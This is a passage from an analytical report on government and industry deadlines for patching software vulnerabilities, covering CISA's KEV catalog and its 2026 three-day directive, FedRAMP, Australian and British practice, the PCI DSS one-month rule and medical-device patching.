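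### Whether the deadlines made the difference

KEV flaws disappear three and a half times faster than others, but the catalog may not explain the whole difference. CISA picks flaws that attackers are using and that have a clear remedy. Organisations would fix such flaws faster than average even without the catalog, because vendors and the press warn about them and because there is something to install. Goldstein and colleagues found that agencies fixed KEV flaws nine days faster than other flaws on average, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems, but the choice of flaws may explain part of these differences too.

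Organisations fix the more dangerous flaws in the catalog faster. In Bitsight's data, they fixed critical KEV flaws in a median of 137 days, high-severity ones in 238 and medium ones in 517. They were also two and a half times faster to fix flaws that ransomware gangs use than to fix the rest. CISA's due dates did not generally depend on the severity score or on ransomware, so they cannot explain most of these differences. However, nearly all the organisations in the sample were outside the directive, and the federal agencies bound by it may pay closer attention to the dates.

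Comparing agencies with other organisations is a better test of the deadlines' effect, because both groups face the same listed flaws. But the groups differ in more than the deadline. CISA scans agencies constantly, gives their leaders a scorecard comparing agencies, and helps them get resources. Agencies had also worked under patching orders for six years before the catalog opened. They might have met CISA's dates more often than the average business even if CISA had published the catalog as advice.

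CISA's comparison of changes over time handles this better, because agencies that were always more diligent would have started from a better level but not necessarily improved more. The governments and companies that CISA scanned on request improved by 31% without being ordered to, so part of the agencies' 72% improvement probably came from things that affected everyone, such as a public list and better scanning tools. The remaining difference is the best evidence that the directive itself had an effect, but it is still uncertain. Agencies may have started with a worse record, which would have left them more easy improvements to make, and the post doesn't give the starting levels. Agencies also got new dashboards during the same period, which came with the directive but are separate from its due dates.

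The directive's original wording created a better test, apparently by accident. A flaw numbered in 2020 got six months and one numbered in 2021 got two weeks, even if CISA listed both on the same day and attackers were using both. If agencies fixed the 2021 flaws much sooner, while organisations outside the directive fixed both groups at about the same speed, the gap would be hard to explain except by the deadline. The test would work only for entries made before CISA began giving old flaws three weeks as well, but those include most of the 257 with six months or more. CISA has the necessary agency records, and Bitsight or Qualys could supply data on the outside organisations.

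Without a test of that kind, the case for the KEV deadlines is reasonable but incomplete. Agencies probably fix listed flaws sooner because of the directive, but it is unknown how much of that comes from the number of days allowed and how much from having a short list and someone checking on progress. The published figures do not show whether agencies fixed flaws sooner when CISA gave them 14 days instead of 21.

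## The three-day rule of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with a single directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), which gives civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them leave the least dangerous until the next system upgrade. CISA's stated reason is that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Eight days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, whose cybersecurity section called for faster guidance on fixing vulnerabilities. CISA said the directive reflects the order's priorities, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

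### Four questions

An agency has to answer four questions about every flaw on every machine.

- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever the machine physically stands.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes if software can reliably find targets, prepare the exploit, deliver it and break in.
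- Does the attacker gain total or partial control? Total control means command of everything the vulnerable software does, or access to all the information on the system.

The definitions come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, by CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University where the sorting method originated. The method does not use severity scores (Carpenter, 2026, *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*). CISA publishes answers to the questions about the catalog, automation and control, so each agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. Because exposure can differ between machines, two machines with the same flaw can have different deadlines.

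The directive's table gives a deadline, in calendar days, for each of the 16 combinations of answers:

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days and triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
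| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

"Triage" here means a forensic check for intruders, and "next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The values come from CERT/CC's version. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, by DePinto and Wang, gives the same deadline for each combination.

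A flaw with any three of the four risk factors must be fixed within three days. Any flaw in the KEV catalog must be fixed within 14 days, even if it has no other risk factor. A flaw that gives an attacker total control of a machine can wait for the next upgrade if it is outside the catalog, the machine is internal and the attack is hard to automate. Triage applies to KEV flaws that give total control if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated.

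Summaries of the table often misstate which flaws fall in the three-day tier. News stories mostly mention the case where all four factors are present, which makes the tier look narrower than it is. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) makes it look too broad by giving three days with triage to every KEV flaw that yields total control. Such a flaw actually gets 14 days if it is on an internal machine and attackers can't automate the attack.

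For most flaws, the table is stricter than the rules it replaced. KEV flaws usually had three weeks and now have two weeks or three days. Flaws outside the KEV catalog on internal machines had no CISA deadline and now have 60 days if an attacker can automate the attack. No KEV flaw qualifies for the upgrade tier, although Tenable describes that tier as a relief from having to act on every KEV flaw. The table does relax the deadline for some flaws on exposed machines. Those with critical or high severity scores had 15 or 30 days under BOD 19-02 and now have 60 if they are outside the catalog, are hard to automate and give only partial control.

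### Two flaws from the first week

Ivanti Sentry is a gateway that controls how mobile devices reach an organisation's internal systems. On Tuesday 9 June Ivanti disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-10520, that lets an attacker without a password run commands with full privileges. The security company watchTowr published a working demonstration the next day. CISA added the flaw to the catalog on Thursday 11 June and set a due date of Sunday 14 June.

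CISA rated the flaw as automatable and giving total control, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*. Those two risk factors and the catalog entry set a deadline of three days, with triage, for every Sentry machine, even if the agency disconnects it from the internet. Between Tuesday and Thursday, before the listing, the same table would have given agencies three days for an exposed machine and 60 days for an internal one.

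There was little evidence behind the listing. Ivanti said attackers had tried the flaw only on honeypots, machines that researchers set up as bait, and that no customer had been hit. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans for vulnerable systems, found 19 vulnerable Sentry machines on the internet, two of them with backdoors. Every agency running the product still had to act over a weekend. CISA counts attempted exploitation as exploitation, so flaws enter the catalog sooner, but some three-day deadlines start when no attack has yet hurt anyone.

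The contrasting flaw, CVE-2026-20262, is in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls the links between an organisation's sites. It lets an attacker who has already logged in create or overwrite any file. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 15 June with a due date of 29 June. ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a security newsletter, attributes the longer deadline to the fact that an attacker must log in first. In the table, a KEV flaw on an exposed machine gets 14 days only if it is hard to automate and gives partial control. If CISA rated this flaw that way, internal machines also have 14 days. If CISA had left it out of the catalog, agencies would have had 60 days to fix exposed machines and until the next upgrade to fix internal ones.

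Some flaws that attackers can use only after logging in still get a deadline of three days rather than two weeks. CISA gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in LiteSpeed's plugin for the cPanel hosting software. An attacker needs an account or a foothold on the server to use the flaw, but can then take over every website on that server. In the table, a KEV flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine has a three-day deadline even if nobody can automate the attack.

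The catalog lists one due date for each flaw, but the deadline can differ between machines. Attackers can exploit the MongoDB flaw of December 2025 without a password, and it leaks fragments of memory, so CISA would probably rate it as automatable with partial control. An agency would then have three days to fix an exposed database server and 14 to fix an internal one. Staff who follow the listed date would either rush the internal server or fix the exposed one late.

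The deadline's starting point is also awkward. ENKVA reports that the deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. Suppose an agency finds an unlisted flaw with a 60-day deadline, and CISA lists it 20 days later, which cuts the deadline to three days. Read literally, the rule makes the agency 17 days late already. CISA presumably means three days from the listing, since the catalog's due dates run from then.

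### Checking for intruders

Forensic triage is a quick check of a machine for signs that an attacker has already broken in. The case of Oracle's PeopleSoft, which many large organisations use for personnel and finance, shows why patching quickly is not enough. Attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-35273 before Oracle released a fix on 10 June, so even an agency that patched that day could already have had an intruder on its server. CISA listed the flaw on 12 June, noted its use in ransomware attacks and gave agencies until 15 June to fix it.

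A short deadline also puts evidence of an attack at risk. Installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which erases its memory, and some of that evidence exists only in memory. CISA therefore advises staff to collect evidence before they patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended schedule, which starts when CISA lists the flaw.

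| Hours after listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team and set up communications outside the suspect network |
| 2–24 | Copy data that would vanish at shutdown, then install critical patches |
| 6–24 | Contain affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
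| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

An agency that follows this schedule has one day to patch and spends the other two investigating what happened. The schedule is recommended, but the three-day limit is binding.

The rule doesn't make clear how thorough the check must be. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the requirement vague and predicts that most agencies will search their logs for known signs of the attack. Such a search takes little work, but it misses intruders whose tools nobody has described yet, and an attack is more likely to involve such tools in the first three days than later. The table may also leave a gap. If a KEV flaw gives total control but is hard to automate, the table requires triage for exposed servers but not internal ones. An agency that disconnects an exposed server on the first day therefore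 moves it into the 14-day group, where triage isn't required. A careful agency would still check the server, because attackers may have been inside for weeks.

### Deadlines for agencies and for cloud providers

The directive required agencies to start revising their patching policies immediately and to update their procedures within 60 days, by early August. The deadlines in the table become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued, but CISA has been listing three-day due dates in the catalog since 11 June.

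By December, agencies must also have a process that continuously identifies and labels every machine reachable from outside. Agencies whose systems don't report automatically to CISA's dashboard must send this information every seven days. IANS Research writes that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA scans from and now have to unblock them. Without those scans, CISA would have to rely on the agencies' own lists of exposed machines.

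The rules cover agency systems that contractors or cloud companies run, and the agency remains responsible for them. IANS Research finds this unusually onerous, because agencies buy cloud services through a federal programme, FedRAMP, that is supposed to certify their security. In a notice of 16 June, FedRAMP (2026) brought forward its own new vulnerability rules to match the directive. Cloud providers must now comply by 7 December 2026, instead of by 1 June 2027 with a grace period until January 2028. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

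Cloud providers face a penalty that agencies have not faced under CISA's directives, because a provider that loses certification may lose its federal customers. FedRAMP offsets this by giving providers more flexibility in how they comply. They must fix KEV flaws within CISA's deadlines unless they have valid technical reasons not to. They also may not have to remove a flaw if they mitigate it so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. FedRAMP is stricter in requiring providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

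That assumption deals with missing data, one of the directive's practical problems. CISA says it publishes its answers on automation and control for every CVE identifier. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put the actual coverage at 45.8%. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, sells the missing answers, and the percentage may include many flaws from before CISA began this work. But where an answer is missing, agency staff have to supply it, and on an exposed machine that answer can determine whether they have three days or 60 to fix the flaw. Carpenter adds that few commercial scanning tools could sort flaws by the four questions when the directive came out.

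### How much work the table creates

Before issuing the directive, CISA used the new table to sort the flaws at one large agency. Chris Butera of CISA told reporters that about 1% fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. He expected that agencies could put off minor flaws and use the time for urgent ones.

The exercise shows how the work divides, but it did not test whether staff could finish the urgent part in three days. The 60% figure may also overstate the time saved. Only flaws that are outside the catalog and on internal machines qualify for the upgrade tier, and CISA's earlier directives set no deadline for those. Agencies save time only if their own policies already required them to fix such flaws sooner.

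Beardsley, quoted by CyberScoop, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. That prediction and the 1% figure can both be right because they cover different sets of flaws. CISA counted flaws on machines at one moment, most of which were probably old or minor. Beardsley was thinking of new catalog entries, and four of the first five added after the directive had three-day deadlines. Before 2026, CISA had rarely allowed less than a week.

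The old catalog gives a rough idea of how often three-day deadlines will come. By Beardsley's count, a third of its entries allow a takeover across the network. If all of those are automatable and give total control, agencies would have three days to fix them on every machine, exposed or not. The catalog has grown by roughly 200 entries a year since 2023, so a third of the new entries would mean more than one such deadline a week, before counting flaws that get three days only on exposed machines. No agency runs every product in the catalog, but a large department runs many of them.

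The deadline is harder to meet because it is counted in calendar days, including weekends and holidays. The fix for a flaw listed on a Thursday is due on Sunday, and the fix for one listed on a Friday is due on Monday. For both Ivanti Sentry and PeopleSoft, agencies had one working day after the day of listing. The fix for a flaw in an editing tool for the Joomla website software was due on 19 June, a federal holiday.

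### Whether agencies can do it

Past fix times, such as the 43-day median in Verizon's data, are discouraging. Beardsley was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up with three-day deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Carpenter points to the committees that approve changes to computer systems in many large organisations. If such a committee meets once a week, the three days can pass before anyone starts work on a fix.

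CISA replies that it discussed the shorter deadlines with several agencies beforehand, and that the three-day tier is small. The low averages come from organisations working through long lists of flaws without a legal deadline, so they don't show what an agency could do with a handful of urgent ones. An agency can make some of the changes in advance. For example, it can approve emergency patches as a class, so that the committee doesn't have to meet for each one. It can also take machines off the internet that don't need to be there. Taking a machine offline extends the three-day deadline to 60 days for an automatable, total-control flaw outside the catalog, and to 14 days for an automatable KEV flaw that gives only partial control, but it doesn't change the deadline for a flaw like Ivanti's.

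The three-day deadline will probably be realistic for products that update automatically, and for servers an agency can switch off for a few hours. It looks much less realistic for network equipment, such as the Cisco routers and switches that took organisations months to fix, and for flaws in components inside other products. An agency that misses the deadline on 2% of its machines is still much safer than one that takes six weeks to fix them all, if it knows which machines it missed.

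### Flaws that attackers reach first

Wiley Rein's lawyers object that the guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. Listing can take days, as it did for two flaws of October 2026 in PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that the flaws caused worldwide alarm on 20 October. CISA published a warning the next day but did not add them to the catalog until the evening of 26 October, with a due date of 29 October. By the due date, the flaws had been public for nine days. Companies had recorded thousands of failed attacks, though nobody had confirmed a successful one.

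The new table partly answers this objection, because agencies must still fix a flaw outside the catalog within three days if it is automatable, gives total control and is on an exposed machine. If the PHP flaws met those conditions, agencies that found them on exposed servers on 21 October would have had to fix them by 24 October, two days before the listing. This rule becomes binding only on 7 December, and it depends on CISA publishing its ratings within hours. It also doesn't cover flaws on exposed machines that give total control but are hard to automate. Agencies have 14 days to fix those unless CISA confirms an attack.

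Wiley Rein's lawyers also object that the guidance does not address flaws with no patch. This matters more for flaws outside the KEV catalog than for those in it, because CISA has required a clear remedy before listing a flaw. Outside the catalog, the deadline can start as soon as the agency finds the flaw. CISA tells agencies to contact it about special cases where patching would cause severe difficulty. For PHP, it advised organisations to take systems offline if they could not update them at once, and dozens of governments and businesses took websites down.

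Disconnecting a system always meets the deadline, but it may do more harm than the attack it prevents. Some PHP sites run versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them. An agency that depends on such a site to take applications from the public has to choose between closing the service and breaking the rule, unless CISA grants it more time. The flaw was one of the most publicised of the year, but in about six days owners had patched only a little under a quarter of the PHP services visible on the internet, or more than 10 million of 42 million, according to the scanning company Censys.

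### The case for waiting

Patches can also do damage, and *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) makes the classic argument for delaying them. A new patch may be faulty. That risk falls as other users run into the faults and the maker corrects them, but the risk of attack grows in the meantime. The best time to patch is when another day's delay would raise the expected cost of an attack by as much as it would lower the expected cost of a bad patch. The paper concluded from the patches and attacks of that period that the best times were around 10 and 30 days after release.

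The same reasoning gives very different answers for different flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that one patch in 20 would break an important system, that other users discover half of the remaining faults every five days, and that a successful attack costs ten times as much as a breakage. Waiting one day after release then saves an expected 0.65% of the cost of a breakage. If the median time to a first attack is 60 days and the organisation has no other protection, that day also adds a 1.15% chance of an attack, which is equivalent to 11.5% of the cost of a breakage, so the organisation should patch at once. For a flaw with a 1% chance of attack in a year, the day's wait adds an expected cost of only about 0.03% of a breakage, and the organisation should wait until about day 23.

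The argument for waiting is strong for the great majority of flaws, which nobody ever exploits, and the directive's 60-day and upgrade tiers allow it. In the three-day tier, the argument fails unless a breakage would be unusually expensive. With the same invented figures, a breakage would have to cost about 1.8 times as much as an attack. That could be true of a system that controls air traffic or pays benefits, and an agency running one has good reason to ask CISA for more time.

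Critics of hasty updates often cite the CrowdStrike outage, which mainly shows the risk of installing an update everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained instructions for detecting attacks, not a fix for a vulnerability, and customers could not delay it, so the case is weak evidence about patching deadlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so a test on a few machines that morning would have prevented most of the damage. Three days is long enough for such a test but too short to find slower faults, such as a patch that corrupts records at the end of the month.

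### Australia and Britain

Other governments have moved in the same direction, and Australia's deadline is shorter than CISA's. The Essential Eight, a set of protective measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, gives organisations 48 hours to patch internet-facing services if the vendor rates the flaw as critical or a working exploit exists, and two weeks otherwise. The 48 hours start when the vendor releases the patch, whether or not the flaw has been officially listed. For Ivanti Sentry, they would have ended on 11 June, the day CISA added the flaw to its catalog.

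Most Australian government bodies still did not meet the standard years after the government set the 48-hour deadline. By the directorate's count, the share that reached the second of the standard's three maturity levels across all eight measures fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. The directorate tightened the standard between the two counts, including its patching requirements. A body can fail on any of the eight measures, so the figures don't show how many missed the 48-hour deadline.

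Britain has put more of its effort into finding flaws and chasing the people responsible for fixing them. Its Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies, tells each one what to fix and how, and follows up until the flaw is gone. In early 2026 the government reported that the time to fix serious flaws in the domain name system, which directs users to the right website, had fallen from about 50 days to eight, and the time to fix other flaws from 53 days to 32. These are the government's own before-and-after figures, without a comparison group. Domain name flaws are often quick to correct once somebody notices them, so the fall to 32 days is the better guide to what scanning and reminders can do for ordinary software. Thirty-two days is still about a month longer than CISA's three-day tier allows.

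## The one-month rule for payment card systems

The best-known patching deadline outside government comes from a private contract. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) gives organisations that handle card data one month to install a patch for a critical flaw. The month starts when the vendor releases the patch, whether or not anybody has exploited the flaw. This deadline is about ten times as long as the three-day limit for US federal agencies.

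### Who writes the standard and who enforces it

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006 to maintain the standard. An advisory board of 64 member organisations can vote on new standards and major revisions before their release, according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The standard applies to anyone who accepts, processes, stores or transmits card data, including small shops.

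The Council does not enforce its own rules, as *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (PCI SSC, 2018) confirms. A merchant that wants to take cards signs a contract with an acquirer, the bank that collects card payments on its behalf. The acquirer's contract with the card brands obliges it to make its merchants follow the standard. The Compliance Atlas' *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2026) describes this as enforcement through merchant agreements, not regulation. A brand can fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant, and the acquirer can stop handling the merchant's card payments. Few retailers could survive for long without card payments, so this threat is more serious than anything in CISA's directives.

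The largest merchants hire a qualified assessor, who writes a report on compliance each year. Most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The acquirer or card brand decides what proof it will accept, and PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (August 2026) told merchants to always confirm this with the organisation that receives their reports.

### From risk ranking to deadline

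Requirement 6.3.1 of the current version, 4.0.1, makes each organisation rank its own vulnerabilities. Staff collect information from vendors, public databases and their own scans, then judge how much harm each flaw could do in their systems and identify at least those that are critical or high-risk. They don't have to accept anyone else's rating, according to PCI SSC's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*. If a flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 but sits on a machine with no network connection, a retailer could reasonably rank it lower.

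Requirement 6.3.3 sets deadlines according to those ranks, and Requirement 11.3 adds regular scans. The 60- and 90-day periods below are examples from the standard's guidance, reprinted in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.3.3*. An organisation may replace them with other periods if it can justify its choice.

| Flaw | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Ranked critical by the organisation | One month from the patch's release |
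| Ranked high | A period the organisation sets, for example 60 days |
| Ranked lower | A period the organisation sets, for example 90 days |
| Scored 4.0 or more by CVSS and found by an external scan | Before the passing scan due every three months |

An outside company approved by the Council carries out the external scans, which cover internet-facing addresses. If it finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, the organisation must fix the flaw and have the system scanned again until it passes. TrustedSec's *PCI DSS Vulnerability Management* points out that this applies however the organisation itself ranks the flaw. For internal scans, the organisation must fix flaws it ranked critical or high, but it can deal with lesser ones in another way, such as switching off the vulnerable service, if a written risk analysis supports that. Since March 2025, internal scanners have had to log in to the machines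 they examine, wherever the machines allow it, because they miss many flaws otherwise.

Like CISA's early directives, the external scans rely on severity scores and ignore whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. They are also infrequent, so if a vendor discloses a flaw the day after a scan and staff overlook the affected server, almost three months can pass before the next scan finds it. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the Council, Young encourages organisations to scan more often and to use the KEV catalog when ranking flaws, but the standard requires neither.

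The one-month limit briefly covered more flaws. Version 3.2.1, which the Council retired in March 2024, applied it only to critical patches. Version 4.0 extended it to "critical or high-security" patches, as quoted in Cloudaware's *6.3.3 All system components are protected from known vulnerabilities*. In June 2024 the Council released version 4.0.1, which responded to feedback from its members and restored the narrower limit, according to PCI SSC's *Just Published* (2024). Version 4.0 expired at the end of that year, so the wider limit was compulsory for nine months at most.

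The narrower limit gives organisations a reason to rank a flaw as "high" instead of "critical", because that can double the time they have to fix it. An assessor can challenge the ranking, but normally sees it only once a year.

### Meeting the aim another way

Some organisations can't install a patch within a month. A chain of petrol stations, for example, may have to wait for the maker of its payment terminals to approve an operating system update. The chain can use a compensating control, which is a different protection in place of the missed requirement. It could put the terminals on a separate network that can reach only the payment processor. It must document a technical or business reason, and the control must match the "intent and rigor" of the original rule, according to the standard's text on WithPCI. An assessor reviews the arrangement every year.

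The customized approach is for organisations that could follow the rule but prefer to meet its objective with controls they design themselves. PCI SSC guidance published on 10 June 2026 describes the approach as suitable only for organisations with dedicated risk management staff. An assessor who helped design a control cannot assess it. Merchants that assess themselves can't use the approach unless they bring in a trained assessor, and card brands and acquirers may restrict it further.

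The stated objective for patching is that "system components cannot be compromised via the exploitation of a known vulnerability". Taken literally, this is much stricter than the one-month limit, because it allows no time between the first exploit and the fix. The standard refers organisations to this objective when they design a compensating control. A company that follows the ordinary rule may therefore leave known flaws open for a month, while a company that chooses another method has to show that attackers couldn't use them.

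### Compliant and exposed for 26 days

Suppose a vendor releases a patch for its web-shop software on 1 September and a retailer ranks the flaw as critical. Attackers begin exploiting it on 3 September. The retailer tests the patch, waits for a quiet night and installs it on 29 September, 28 days after its release. The retailer has complied with the standard, although attackers could have broken in at any time during the previous 26 days.

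The retailer's risk depends on how quickly attackers reach the vulnerable shops. If they work at a steady rate and reach half of the shops within 60 days of starting, the retailer has a 26% chance of being attacked before it patches. If they reach half within 14 days, the chance is 72%. Installing the patch on day 5 would cut these chances to 3% and 14%. The two speeds are invented, but the second is close to the median wait in CrowdSec's data on internet-facing servers.

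An assessor who visits the following March will compare the patches installed on a sample of machines with the vendor's list and find this one in place. The assessor is supposed to check the time limit too, but that requires reliable records of when staff installed each patch. Without them, the assessor can't tell a patch installed on day 45 from one installed on day 28.

The patching rule also doesn't require the retailer to look for intruders before installing the patch, although CISA's directive requires this for the most dangerous flaws it covers. Other parts of the standard require log reviews and tools that detect changed files, which may reveal a thief who broke in during the second week of September.

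### What assessors find between audits

The most detailed compliance figures come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, whose latest data are from 2023. Six assessment companies, including Verizon, supplied anonymised reports from interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier annual assessment, so the interim results show how many had kept their protections in place since. Verizon does not claim that the sample represents all organisations that handle cards.

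The share that met every requirement rose from 48.4% in 2015 to 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and rose again to 43.4% in 2020. It then dropped to 14.3% in 2023. The table gives more recent results for the rules on software flaws. Its 2020 figures come from Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022).

| Share of organisations fully meeting | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole standard | 43.4% | 32.4% | 14.3% |
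| Requirement 6, secure systems and software | 70.5% | 58.8% | 52.4% |
| The patching rule within Requirement 6 | – | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| The rule on vulnerability scans | – | 71.4% | 61.5% |

About a quarter of organisations therefore failed the patching rule in 2023. That rule, then numbered 6.2, included the one-month limit for critical patches, but an organisation could also fail it for missing a less urgent patch. The decline in compliance with Requirement 6 between 2022 and 2023 came from its other rules, such as those on approving changes and writing secure software. Organisations did worse on scanning. One in five could not show four passing internal scans from the previous year, and 17% could not show that they had dealt with high-risk flaws and scanned again.

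The figure of 14.3% makes security look worse than it was, because an organisation counts as fully compliant only if it passes every test. On average, only 4.5% of controls were missing. The sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 organisations in 2023 and 34 in 2022, in which case the number in full compliance fell from 11 to nine while the sample nearly doubled. With so few organisations, the result for the patching rule could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so its small rise since 2022 is weak evidence of improvement. Verizon's earlier figures drew on more data, about 400 new assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*.

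Some organisations probably passed without patching in time. In 2020, 13.9% used a compensating control for the patching rule. In 2023, 15.9% used one under Requirement 6, either for patching or for approving changes.

The data leave out merchants that only fill in a questionnaire, who are the least likely to have security staff. The data also predate the login requirement for internal scans and the surge in AI-found flaws in 2026. Even newer data would only describe each organisation on the day of its assessment, and Verizon suggests that some organisations attend to their controls mainly when the annual assessment approaches. If so, the assessment makes them look more secure than they are for most of the year.

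### Breached merchants

Verizon's investigators also examined nearly 300 thefts of card data between 2010 and 2016. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time. The finding is about ten years old.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Compliance was rare at the start of that period, and Digital Transactions recounts that 92.5% of organisations in Verizon's 2013 report failed their interim assessment. But if the standard made no difference, we would still expect about 22 of 300 breached organisations to have been compliant, even with a compliance rate of only 7.5% throughout.

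The comparison isn't fair, though. An assessor checks a sample of machines, while an investigator studies the whole break-in and starts from proof that something went wrong. Many companies that passed an assessment would probably fail such an investigation even if nobody had attacked them. Vijayan (2015) reported that the Council rejected breached companies' claims that they had been compliant, arguing that a fully compliant company could not be breached. That argument is circular, and it is wrong for patching. In the September example, a thief who used the flaw on day 10 would have robbed a retailer that was within its deadline.

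Investigators would have to examine just as thoroughly similar companies that had not been breached to measure how much protection the standard gives. Verizon's finding shows that breached companies had usually neglected something the standard already required, but it can't show how many of them would have avoided a breach under a shorter patching deadline.

### No change to the limit in 2026

By 10 November 2026 the Council had not changed the one-month limit or publicly proposed changing it. From 3 June to 20 July it collected comments on version 4.0.1, which PCI SSC's *Request for Comments* described as the start of the standard's next iteration. PCI SSC's accompanying *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) asked whether the standard needed revising and whether particular requirements should change because of AI and mobile technology, but suggested no new patching period. Members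 may have proposed one, but their comments are covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

The Council's bulletin of 4 August dealt with self-assessment. On 10 November, Malone's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (2026) announced advice on outside suppliers. None of the Council's other blog posts that autumn announced a new limit, although the Council had warned in a press release of 31 August, *PCI Security Standards Council Celebrates 20 Years* (PCI SSC, 2026), that criminals use AI to find vulnerabilities at a speed that "leaves traditional defenses struggling to keep up".

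A shorter limit could take years to come into force. The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022, retired the previous version two years later and gave organisations until March 2025 to meet the new requirements. Version 4.0.1 became the only version in force about a year after the first comments, but it added no requirements.

### Whether to keep one month

Merchants have good reasons to want a stable rule. Millions of them are small businesses that depend on a web host or a till supplier for updates. Even the shortest questionnaire, for merchants that outsource all their card handling, includes the patching rule. A new deadline means new contracts, software and training, which can take time and money away from security. Verizon thinks the move to version 4.0 probably contributed to the fall in full compliance in 2023.

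A shorter deadline would also be difficult to check, because an assessor who comes once a year would need dated records from every machine. Merchants that assess themselves would only tick a box, and a three-day limit checked this way might lead to more false answers than fast patches.

The standard also doesn't rely on patching alone. Buan (2026), head of security at the payments company Wind River Payments, argues in *Why Security Fundamentals Still Matter in the Age of AI* that the standard's older measures, such as dividing networks and restricting access, still stop attackers who use AI.

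Buan nevertheless considers quarterly patching too slow when attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, but the standard's example allows 90 days for lower-ranked flaws. CrowdSec's figures suggest one month is also too slow for many critical flaws. An organisation may patch faster than the rule requires, but the standard does not help its security manager justify an emergency outage on day 3 to install a patch.

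Many of the objections to a general change would not apply to a second limit of a few days for flaws that attackers are already using against internet-facing systems. This limit would cover few flaws, because only some of an organisation's exploited flaws would be on internet-facing systems that handle cards. Approved scanning companies could check for them every week without waiting for an assessor. Small merchants would still need their suppliers to act in time, so acquirers would have to put the limit into suppliers' contracts too.

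The Council would also need a suitable list of exploited flaws. The KEV catalog serves US federal interests, so a flaw in a shopping-cart plugin may never qualify, even if thieves are using it to steal card numbers. A deadline based on VulnCheck's longer list would cover more such flaws but give merchants much more to fix.

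## Medical devices: fixing flaws where a patch can harm a patient

A faulty patch on an infusion pump can give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets no fixed limit like CISA's three days or the card industry's one month. The law requires makers of newer devices to offer patches for critical flaws "as soon as possible", and the FDA encourages all makers to finish within 60 days. These rules apply to device makers, while CISA's directives and the card standard mostly apply to the organisations that use a product.

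### Why devices are slow to patch

Before releasing a patch, a maker has to validate it by testing that it removes the flaw and that the device still does its clinical job. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) also asks makers to check that a fix doesn't create new risks. The FDA typically doesn't need to review a routine patch before release, but it may need to review a larger change, such as a new operating system.

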